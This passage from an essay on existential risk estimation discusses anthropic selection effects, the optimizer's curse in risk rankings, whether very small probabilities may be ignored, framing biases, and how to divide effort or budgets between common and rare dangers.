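
Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the selection effect gives no reason to distrust the record. His main point is that our long survival is itself evidence of low risk, which Ćirković and colleagues leave out. Once we include this evidence, it cancels the selection effect.

Suppose, for example, that geologists find one eruption in 11 periods, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. If the chance of an eruption per period is 1/11, the probability that exactly one eruption occurs and we survive it is about 3.9%. If the chance is 1/2, that probability is about 0.05%. The evidence therefore favours 1/11 over 1/2 by a factor of about 72. The 10% survival chance multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

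Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have observed our extinction, so the selection effect doesn't apply to her, and she can use the eruption record in the ordinary way. But she and a human geologist have the same evidence about volcanoes, and it would be odd if they had to draw different conclusions from it just because one of them is human.

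Crisford (2022) had used a similar comparison in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagining a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky have seen unusually few catastrophes, but once they know the historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

The strength of Thomas's argument depends partly on how people should reason about their own place among all observers, which remains controversial. In a reply to Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the commenter trammell supposed that the annual chance of a fatal eruption is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one year of survival, the probability that the chance is 1/2 falls from 50% to about 36%, just as it would after a year without rain if rain had the same two possible chances. The two main rules for reasoning about observers, the self-indication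 assumption and its chief rival, both give this answer for the eruption, at least if the world can last no more than two years.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found a small exception. With two planets instead of one, the rival rule gives 38.5% and the self-indication assumption gives 35.7%. trammell attributes the difference to the doomsday argument, not to any special problem with records of survival. Survival would be completely uninformative only under a much stranger rule, which neither commenter thought anyone had defended.

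Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the selection effect more seriously than Thomas does, but it changed their results little. They modelled a species that must reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before it can study its own past. If reaching that stage takes a single chance step, their upper limits on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two, even when the step is extremely unlikely. In a dangerous world, the few species that reach the stage do so quickly, before something kills them. Because their members usually look back on a short history, a long history is still reassuring evidence that the risk is low.

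The record is uninformative only if the stage almost always takes a very long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake, because it means taking as given that humans reached this stage and ignoring that this is evidence about the risk.

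Thomas has the stronger argument, at least for long-standing dangers. If a natural scenario looks rare in the geological record, the fact that we survived to read the record isn't much of a reason to think the scenario is more common than it appears.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Doubt raises very small probability estimates and lowers very high ones. This matters for rare scenarios because people often call a danger rare by comparison with the danger at the top of a list, and the estimate for that top danger is especially likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. When people rank several uncertain estimates, error has probably inflated the highest one.

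Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and every estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. The highest estimate will almost always be 3% and the lowest about 0.33%. Even if nobody is biased, the top danger then looks nine times as likely as the bottom one, although they are equally likely.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the idea to existential risks with a computer simulation. It has four steps:

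1. The program draws the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. The minimum is one in ten million, and each tenfold increase in probability makes threats at least that likely ten times rarer.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About two thirds of the estimates end up within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction, and the rest are further off.
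3. It picks the highest estimate, with a cap of 100%.
4. It repeats the process thousands of times and compares the winning estimates with the true probabilities.

The top threat typically has an estimated probability of about 1% and a true probability of about one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

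The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. Increasing the typical error by another factor of ten makes the overestimate about a hundred times larger. Even if the estimators understate the threats by a factor of 1,000 on average, the estimate for the top threat is still about ten times too high.

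titotal chose the large errors because forecasters disagree so much, with answers to some survey questions spanning 11 orders of magnitude. There's also little data to correct them. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that even a good count of deaths caused by AI so far would describe current technology, and not the future systems that people worry about.

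The choice of true probabilities is harder to defend. Many natural hazards, such as earthquakes and floods, roughly follow power laws, but those laws relate small and large events of the same kind, while the simulation compares different kinds of danger. titotal says the argument is most likely to fail here. With the chosen minimum probability, a list of 100 threats has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one with a true probability of 1% or more, so the simulation assumes from the start that large existential risks hardly ever exist. titotal set the minimum so that the winning estimates would look realistic, but a higher minimum with smaller errors could produce a similar list.

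Commenters on *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* raised a related objection. One argued that the true probabilities in the simulation span too narrow a range, about a factor of 100, while the errors span far too wide a range. In response, titotal widened the range of probabilities and narrowed the range of errors. In an example run with these changes, the true probabilities spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate fell substantially but was still more than a factor of 100.

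The commenter also pointed out that an average of many people's estimates is less noisy than a single person's. Averaging helps if their errors are independent, but if they've all read the same books and believe the same mistaken argument, it won't remove the mistake.

Another objection raises the same issue. If random errors decided the ranking, different groups should put different dangers first, yet AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases repeatedly rank near the top. titotal replies that the groups have influenced one another, so an early overestimate could have spread through the field. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both agreement and disagreement between groups would fit it.

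Estimators may also have corrected for the curse already. The charity evaluator GiveWell cut its estimate for deworming by a factor of about eight because the evidence relied so much on a single trial. titotal found no such explicit adjustment in estimates of existential risk. Some people may adjust informally, for example by saying 5% when they find arguments for 20% convincing. The simulation does not account for such corrections, because it treats every estimate as the truth multiplied by an error.

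The dangers that people know least about also tend to rank too high. In another version of the simulation, estimates were typically off by a factor of 100 for 50 threats and by a factor of ten for the other 50. In the median case, the top threat from the more uncertain group looked 175 times as likely as the top threat from the other group, but was actually only a quarter as likely. In Ord's table, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If his estimate for AI is much more uncertain, titotal argues, he could reasonably correct for the curse and conclude that nuclear war is the bigger danger.

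The factor of 50,000 depends too much on the chosen inputs to use as a correction, but a much smaller factor would be enough to change which dangers count as rare. If the 20% for danger A were ten times too high, A would be at 2%, the same as B. Their combined risk would be about 4% instead of 21.6%, and B would account for half of it without having become any more likely.

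## May a sufficiently unlikely scenario be ignored?

The standard theory of rational choice sets no probability below which a danger stops mattering. It ranks options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so on Ord's figure of one in a million, the expected loss from an asteroid strike this century is about 8,000 lives. For a danger with a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, or ten million if we include Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Halving the probability halves the expected loss but never brings it to zero, and a large enough potential loss can offset any number of halvings.

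One argument for the theory is that over many gambles the average result will very probably be close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles come up. The argument is also weak in the case of extinction, which can happen only once. The other main argument derives the theory from axioms about consistent preferences and doesn't depend on repeated gambles.

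### The case for a cut-off

If no chance is too small to count, tiny chances can determine every decision. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* imagines a donor with two options. An anti-malaria charity would certainly save a thousand lives. A research project on a mythical substance would almost certainly fail, but has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The project's expected value is a billion lives, far more than the charity's thousand. Philosophers call favoring such long shots fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the view that, for any certain outcome and any probability above zero, there is some better outcome worth choosing instead at that probability.

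Such cases are easy to construct for existential risk. Kosonen retells a story by Balfour in which a stranger in a pub warns of a secret plot to release a deadly disease. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's ale is also developing a vaccine and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the listener can save humanity by buying him a pint. The stranger's claim is almost certainly false, but because the whole future is at stake, even a tiny chance that it is true may be enough to justify buying the pint. The stranger adds that anyone who reasons by expected value will have to spend every waking moment working out which action is least likely to destroy humanity.

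Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in the eighteenth century, and others have proposed specific cut-offs, which Kosonen collects:

| Proposed by | Cut-off | Where it comes from | Is Ord's asteroid risk (1 in a million) below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
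| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | Yes |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 | Yes |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of about 50 tails in a row | No |

Monton thinks each person may choose, within reason, the probability below which they ignore a scenario. Kosonen finds this more acceptable for private choices than for ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better.

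Monton's own cut-off is high enough to dismiss the most extravagant promises, but too low to dismiss the risk from asteroids. Kosonen cites an estimate of 1 in 15 billion for extinction by a large asteroid in the next hundred years, which is far below Ord's figure but still more than 100,000 times Monton's cut-off. A collider disaster, which Mangano puts at 10^−40, would fall below the cut-off only if one ignores the chance of a mistake in the calculation.

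Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason for a cut-off. Evidence is often too imprecise to determine a very small probability, and rounding it down to zero is then sometimes reasonable. This argument might apply to the stranger in the pub. It is less convincing for a danger with a plausible mechanism, because doubt about a one-in-a-billion estimate is usually a reason to raise the estimate.

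### The division problem

If a danger has a probability of 1% and the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, the danger is a hundred times too likely to ignore as a single scenario. But the same danger can be described as 200 mutually exclusive variants, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Variants of an engineered disease, for example, might differ in where the outbreak starts. Each variant is below the cut-off, so someone who judges them one at a time ends up ignoring the whole 1%.

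Any danger falls below a probability cut-off if the scenario specifies its timing narrowly enough. Danger A has a 20% probability over the century, but if the risk is spread evenly, the chance that it strikes on a particular day is only about 1 in 180,000. A lower cut-off requires shorter periods. For Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 to fall below Monton's cut-off, each period has to be shorter than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

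Kosonen gives the example of extinction by asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says it "would be mad" to ignore a high total risk because it can be divided into such narrow scenarios, but that the simplest form of discounting has no obvious way to avoid doing so.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) gives a case where the facts, and not just the choice of words, require a fine description. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building full of civilians. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore risks below 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being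 hit. Because Doris's missile has two different possible bad outcomes, each below the cut-off, she may fire and Boris may not, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

The problem also arises with gains. *How to discount small probabilities* describes a game from Pruss (2022) in which a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N, and the player wins that many dollars. If N is 20,000, the average prize is about $10,000 and the worst result is losing one dollar. But each result has a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, so a player who follows Buffon would ignore all of them.

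### Attempts to repair the cut-off

Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. People ignore every outcome below the cut-off and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%. To prevent the slicing, a naive discounter could treat equally good or bad outcomes as one. If all 200 variants are equally bad, they merge into a single danger of 1%, which is above the cut-off. But extinction in 2090 is less bad than extinction in 2030 because it allows sixty more years of human life. Even a day's delay makes a slight difference, so the danger splits back into variants that are each below the cut-off.

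Another repair is to lower the cut-off as the description gets finer. With 200 variants, it would drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million, and every variant would count. Barrington objects with the case of a third commander, Morris, who is allowed to test his missile because its chance of malfunctioning is just below the original cut-off. Now suppose a successful test also wins him one of thousands of different prizes. Each good outcome is now improbable, so the cut-off has to fall for them all to count. But then the malfunction counts too, and Morris is no longer allowed to test the missile, even though the only change is that a successful test would win him a prize.

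Naive discounting also treats a tiny chance of saving a life as no better than no chance at all. An obvious fix is to let the neglected outcomes break ties, but Kosonen shows that this can still lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse. Suppose the cut-off is 3%, which is unrealistically high but makes the sums easy:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
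| Second option pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second option never pays less than the first, and in one case it pays $90 more. But the chance of $100 is below 3% under both options, so the discounter ignores it. That leaves the first option with a 50% chance of $10 out of a remaining 99%, worth about $5.05, and the second with a 49% chance of $10 out of a remaining 98%, worth exactly $5. The discounter therefore strictly prefers the first option, so a tie-breaking rule would not change the choice.

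People could instead ignore unlikely states of the world, whatever outcomes they lead to, but this can make their preferences circular. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and people ignore states with a probability below 2%. Option X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing, Y always pays $10, and Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. They prefer X to Y, because X's 2% chance of $1,000 meets the cut-off and is worth $20. They prefer Y to Z, because they ignore Z's 1% chance of $1,000. But they also prefer Z to X. When they compare those two, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different pairs of prizes, so they count as separate states with a 1% chance each. People ignore both, and in the remaining states Z pays $1 and X pays nothing.

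The best repair so far is tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) propose in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* after calling the usual version "fatally flawed". A tail discounter ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. Each end contains no more probability than the cut-off allows. This handles the 200 variants well. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, the variants are grouped together at the bottom of the ranking, however finely they are divided, so the discounter ignores the worst 0.01% and still counts the remaining chance of extinction, about 0.99%.

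Tail discounting considers the probability of an outcome at least as bad as the rare scenario, from any cause. A one-in-a-million asteroid strike therefore still counts if other dangers make extinction likely enough. Kosonen also points out that extinction isn't at the bottom of the ranking of outcomes if there is a non-negligible chance of a worse future, such as one full of suffering.

The remaining problem is inconsistency over time. Suppose the worst possible outcome has a probability of 1.5 in 10,000. A tail discounter with Buffon's cut-off would pay a good deal to remove the risk. If a coin toss will first decide whether the danger arises, the probability is only 0.75 in 10,000, and the same person would pay almost nothing, even though they know they will want to pay if the toss goes badly. Kosonen shows that someone can exploit such preferences to make a tail discounter pay for things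 they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help.

### Judging small risks together

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that anyone who neglects small probabilities can end up taking arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose someone receives 200 offers, one after another, each of a small reward in exchange for a 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction, and at most one of these chances can come up. Someone who judges each offer separately and ignores chances this small accepts them all, which adds up to a 1% chance of extinction. Accepting 20,000 such offers would make extinction certain.

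Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, reply that people should judge similar choices together. People already think this way about many everyday risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* observes that they wear seat belts to reduce their overall risk, although the danger on any one trip is tiny. Kosonen gives a similar example of someone firing a gun into the air during a street party. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but quite likely to hit somebody, so it would be absurd to ignore the risk to each person in turn.

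This reply gives the right answer for the 200 variants, which count because their combined probability is 1%. But someone has to decide what belongs in the group. If it contains only one kind of engineered disease, an unrelated danger with a probability of 1 in 20,000 is still ignored. So are a thousand such dangers, although their combined probability is almost 5%. Grouping by mechanism doesn't solve the division problem, because people can also divide mechanisms as finely as they like.

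Grouping scenarios by how they end works better, since the reason for caring about all 200 variants is that each would kill everyone. The relevant probability in the invented example is then the total risk, about 21.7%. As long as that total is above the cut-off, nobody can use the cut-off to dismiss a scenario that adds to it, however rare, such as danger C or an asteroid strike.

A discounter can still argue that people may ignore the small probability of *making a difference*, since one person's work will almost certainly not decide whether humanity survives. Kosonen considers this a stronger argument than the claim that the risks themselves are too small. She replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many defence systems could fire at it. Each is very unlikely to hit the asteroid, but together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignores the small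 chance of success to avoid the small effort of trying, the asteroid will hit the Earth. Under any sensible theory, the operators must therefore consider what they can do together, and the same reasoning applies to people working to prevent other catastrophes.

### The price of every answer

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting cut-offs also has an unwelcome consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then one for a hundred years at 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

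Every theory of risky choice has to say something odd about this sequence:

- A *reckless* theory recommends taking all the trades, and so giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a greater one.
- A *timid* theory permits refusing one of them, although the payoff could be as large as anyone likes and the extra risk is tiny.
- A *non-transitive* theory accepts that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

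Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be, and ignoring small probabilities is timid. Timidity looks particularly bad when applied to dangers. A naive discounter with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would rather face a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of extinction than a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of a single death. Timid theories also make the value of creating good lives here depend on what happens in distant galaxies that nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

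A cut-off also means ignoring differences between the risks below it. Barrington describes a doctor who can give a patient either of two equally effective vaccines, one with a 1 in 100 million chance of being deadly and the other with a 1 in a million chance. If the doctor may ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000, the two are equally acceptable. Using the ignored risks to break ties would solve this case, but not if the deadlier vaccine were a penny cheaper, since the two would no longer be tied. Barrington's other example is a car wired to set off all the world's nuclear warheads if it hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is small enough to ignore, the driver has no more reason to stay at home than the driver of an ordinary car.

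Ignoring scenarios below some probability is probably most defensible as a way to save attention. A reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* recalls believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion, and thinks that taking this seriously would have meant hardly daring to move. The reader argues that people are bad at estimating such probabilities, so below some level it is sensible not to try. That is reasonable for a fear with no plausible mechanism behind it, but it doesn't justify dropping scenarios from a risk assessment one by one without checking their combined probability.

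### Why longer lists seem more dangerous

A strict cut-off makes a finely divided danger disappear. In intuitive judgement, dividing a danger usually has the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with what they called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

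P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A consists of two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more prominent, so the support for the parts can exceed the support for the whole.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler also drew on an earlier experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein about why a car might fail to start. The judged probability of a cause other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine rose from 22% to 44% when the experimenters split these other causes into more specific ones.

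The same thing could easily happen with the 200 variants. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, but giving each variant the higher probability raises the estimated total risk from 1% to 4%.

Extra detail can make a scenario seem likelier, although each detail is one more thing that has to be true. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes an experiment with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both this and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher answers. In a different study, business students about to visit Thailand were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for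 insurance that covered the whole trip.

Yudkowsky notes that when people combine probabilities in their heads, they tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. For seven independent events with a probability of 10% each, that chance is about 52%. The overall risk of extinction is a probability of this kind, since any one of several unlikely events could cause it.

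A long list of rare scenarios can therefore mislead in either direction. Readers who give each entry a small probability and add them up tend to get too high a total, even if no entries overlap, while those who dismiss the entries one at a time get a total of zero. Without the list, readers will probably give too little weight to "extinction from some other cause". It helps to estimate the whole danger directly as well as adding up its parts. If the two totals differ widely, that is a sign that the wording has affected at least one of them.

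Reassurances can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky warns about arguments that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. If the five are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, there is only a 59% chance that all of them hold, even though the list sounds thorough.

### Many steps or many routes

How likely a scenario seems can depend heavily on how it is described. For example, people can argue that an AI catastrophe is unlikely by listing everything that would have to go wrong and multiplying the probabilities, or that it is likely by listing the many different ways it could happen.

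Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept part of both arguments. In their main illustration, a dangerous process leads to an existential result only if it affects the real world, spreads widely, escapes intervention, grows into a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and then defeats efforts at preservation or recovery. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. But the process could begin with an AI system escaping control, deliberate misuse, failures within organisations or competitive pressure, and people might also lose control of their future gradually, without any sudden disaster. They therefore reject using a single multiplication for every case.

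A single route to catastrophe can be much less likely than catastrophe by any route. If a route has six steps, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is about 1.6%. If there are ten such routes and they are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is about 14.6%. If the ten routes always occur together or not at all, because they depend on the same safeguards, that probability is still 1.6%.

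The number of steps also depends partly on how the route is described. Dividing a 50% step into two steps of about 71% each leaves the result the same, but giving both new steps 50% out of habit halves the probability of the whole route. It is also a mistake to estimate each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Intervention, for example, is more likely to fail once the damage has spread around the world. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence for every step and a check on which safeguards the routes share, but they don't estimate the overall probability.

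## Does the same effort save more when spent on a rare danger or on a common one?

A danger can be too likely to ignore and still be a poor use of money. To compare projects, we need to know how much each one raises humanity's overall chance of survival. Suppose a project takes d percentage points off one danger and leaves the others alone. If the dangers are independent, the overall gain is

gain = d × (probability of surviving all the other dangers)

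The formula doesn't include the size of the danger being reduced. In the invented example, A has a probability of 20%, B 2% and C 0.1%. Taking one point off A raises the chance of survival by 0.98 points, because humanity also survives B and C in about 98% of the futures where this work prevents A. Taking one point off B raises it by only 0.80 points, because A still destroys humanity in a fifth of the futures where the work prevents B.

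Removing a percentage point from the common danger is therefore worth only about 1.23 times as much as removing one from the rare danger. A bigger disadvantage of working on a rare danger is that it has so few points to remove. Eliminating C gains 0.078 points, the same as cutting A from 20% to 19.92%.

### Percentage points and shares

The answer depends on whether the same effort reduces the probability of any danger by the same number of percentage points or by the same fraction.

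| Danger | Overall gain from taking 0.1 points off it | Overall gain from halving it |
|---|---|---|
| A (20%) | 0.098 points | 9.8 points |
| B (2%) | 0.080 points | 0.80 points |
| C (0.1%) | 0.078 points | 0.039 points |

If the same effort lowers any danger's probability by the same number of percentage points, working on any of the three is almost equally useful until C's probability reaches zero. If it lowers each probability by the same fraction, work on A reduces risk 12 times as much as work on B and 250 times as much as work on C.

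A project's effect is often more naturally described as the share of a danger it removes. If a network of laboratories stops half of all dangerous outbreaks, it halves the danger from disease, whether that danger started at 2% or at 0.1%. Removing all of C is worth no more than removing 0.4% of A, so a project aimed at a rare danger has to remove a very large share of it to do as much good as one aimed at a common danger. On Ord's figures, and leaving out the other dangers, eliminating the risk from asteroids would gain about as much as removing a hundred-thousandth of the risk from AI.

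The distinction also affects how much an error in a probability estimate matters. If a project takes half a percentage point off B, it gains 0.4 points whether B started at 2% or 4%. If it halves B, it gains twice as much when B started at 4%. Someone who distrusts the estimates can therefore be fairly confident about a project's value if they know how many points it removes, but not if they know only what share of the risk it removes.

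### Choosing a career

Jonas Moss's *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the same arithmetic to a person deciding which danger to work on. A whole career spent on danger k would lower its probability from pₖ to pₖ − dₖ. The person cares only about whether the world survives, and not about which danger ends it. Choosing danger k then multiplies the overall chance of survival by

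1 + dₖ / (1 − pₖ)

so the best career is the one with the highest dₖ/(1 − pₖ).

In Moss's example, three independent dangers could end the world: AI (90% probability), engineered or natural disease (10%) and asteroids (1%). The person choosing between them is good at deflecting asteroids and stopping viruses, but less good at making AI safe. A given cut in AI risk is worth nine times as much as the same cut in disease risk and 9.9 times as much as the same cut in asteroid risk, so working on AI beats working on asteroids despite the person's weaker skills. If they looked at each danger in isolation, they would choose asteroids or disease instead.

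Cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises overall survival by about 0.89 points, so work on AI gets no ninefold or tenfold bonus. Its advantage over asteroid work is so large because the same cut in asteroid risk raises survival by only 0.09 points. AI would destroy nine tenths of the futures that the asteroid work rescues. With Ord's 10% for AI in place of Moss's 90%, that advantage falls from a factor of 9.9 to about 1.1, and personal skill would usually determine which work is the better choice.

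Moss also considers someone who doesn't know the probabilities, or whose career might either solve a problem completely or achieve nothing. The rule still holds if averages replace the known values. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating a 90% danger is equivalent to a guaranteed cut of 0.00009 percentage points.

This version assumes that uncertainty about one danger is independent of uncertainty about the others. A commenter doubted this because some unknowns, such as how well humanity recovers after a civilisation collapses, affect several dangers at once. Moss replied that the assumption will often be reasonable, since our uncertainty about AI probably has little to do with our uncertainty about pandemics. That is plausible for uncertainty about how each danger works, but less so for uncertainty about the quality of governments, which affects the response to both.

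### Dividing a budget

A career usually goes to one danger, while a government or a foundation can divide its money among several. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best division for independent dangers. The overall chance of survival is

∏(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving danger i if none of the budget is spent on it, vᵢ is the amount spent on it, and aᵢ is its addressability, or how much each unit of money adds to that chance. The amounts can't be negative and must add up to the budget T. Elga and colleagues assume that each unit of money spent on a given danger adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any of the dangers.

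The solution depends on a single number for each danger, its survival probability divided by its addressability:

cᵢ = sᵢ / aᵢ

A danger's "complacency", as Elga and colleagues call it, is the amount of money that would double the chance of surviving the danger if returns stayed constant. When complacency is low, each dollar raises the chance of survival by a large proportion, so the danger deserves attention. Complacency can be low because the danger is cheap to reduce or because humanity is unlikely to survive it.

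Each factor in the product equals aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ). Nobody can change the aᵢ, so the task is to make the product of the (cᵢ + vᵢ) as large as possible, and their sum is fixed. A product with a fixed sum is largest when its factors are equal, just as a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. The first money should therefore go to the danger with the lowest c. Once spending has raised that danger's total to the next lowest c, both dangers receive equal amounts until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. If k dangers receive money and c̄ is the average of their c values, each of them gets

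vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

and the rest get nothing. To find k, rank the dangers from the lowest c to the highest and include as many as possible without giving any of them zero or less.

Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Suppose a budget can raise the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%. The first option improves the overall chance of survival more, even though it adds only 5 points and the second adds 40. The chance of surviving both catastrophes starts at 4% × 40% = 1.6%. The first option raises it to 3.6%, and the second to 3.2%.

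If the budget can be divided and returns are constant, splitting it between the two catastrophes does better than spending it all on either one. Since c is 0.8 budgets for the first catastrophe and 1.0 for the second, the formula assigns 60% of the money to the first and 40% to the second. The two survival chances rise to 7% and 56%, and the chance of surviving both rises to 3.92%. A fairly even split is right here, although people tend to divide the money too evenly in problems like this.

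For dangers A and B, the survival probabilities are 0.80 and 0.98. B deserves the first money if

0.98 / a_B < 0.80 / a_A

which means that B has to be more than about 1.23 times as addressable as A. For C the threshold is about 1.25, and it would still be 1.25 for a danger a million times rarer. With A at 20%, no independent danger can need a bigger advantage than that, however unlikely it is.

If $100 million can reduce either A or B by one percentage point, B is not addressable enough to be funded first, and the best plan is to spend the first $1.8 billion on A alone. That reduces A from 20% to 2%, the same size as B, and any further money should be split equally between them.

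If $100 million instead takes 1.3 points off B, spending should start with B. About $154 million removes B completely, for an overall gain of 1.6 points, whereas the same money spent on A would have gained about 1.5 points. Any money left over should go to A. Elga and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the budget can't eliminate a danger, an assumption that is most likely to fail for rare dangers.

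### When all the dangers are small

The 4% and 40% case depends on very high risks. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo pointed out to Elga that one of its examples has disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.0774% chance of survival. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%. In that case, the overall gain is almost exactly the sum of the cuts in the separate dangers, so there is no need to multiply the survival chances.

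Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every danger is close to zero, and noted that Ord mentions this in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Grilo replied that the dangers don't even have to be that small, and that 10% is low enough. If two dangers have probabilities r₁ and r₂, and a plan cuts them by d₁ and d₂, the overall gain is

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

If both dangers are 10% or less, each bracket is at least 0.9. For small cuts the last term is negligible, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂.

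Elga then calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the first is worth 10% more than an equal cut in the second. If the chance of surviving the first danger is 80%, the cut in the first is worth about 24% more. Elga concluded that the difference in value is modest for dangers below 10%.

The advantage of the common danger grows quickly once it passes that level:

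| Probability of the common danger | Value of a point off it, compared with a point off a very rare danger |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Whether the product matters therefore depends on how pessimistic someone is. On Ord's figures, the correction is at most about 11%, which is tiny compared with his own factor-of-three margin for each probability, and probably also compared with the uncertainty about how many points a project would remove. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending the world has a strong reason to work on little else. In both cases, though, a rare danger leaves few points to remove. Under Grilo's approximation, a point off C is worth about as much as a point off A, but C has at most a tenth of a point to remove.

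### Diminishing returns and neglected dangers

If returns are constant and the dangers are small, all the money should go to the danger where each dollar removes the most points, until that danger is gone or much smaller. Returns rarely stay constant in practice, because the first researchers on a problem take the easiest and most useful projects and later ones work on what is left. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that constant returns are unrealistic in most cases, and say that a more complicated version of their mathematics can allow for diminishing returns.

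Diminishing returns make it worth spending something on rare dangers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's rule that the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to the total risk. The rule applies when the risks are equally tractable (equally easy to make progress on) or when nobody knows which is more tractable.

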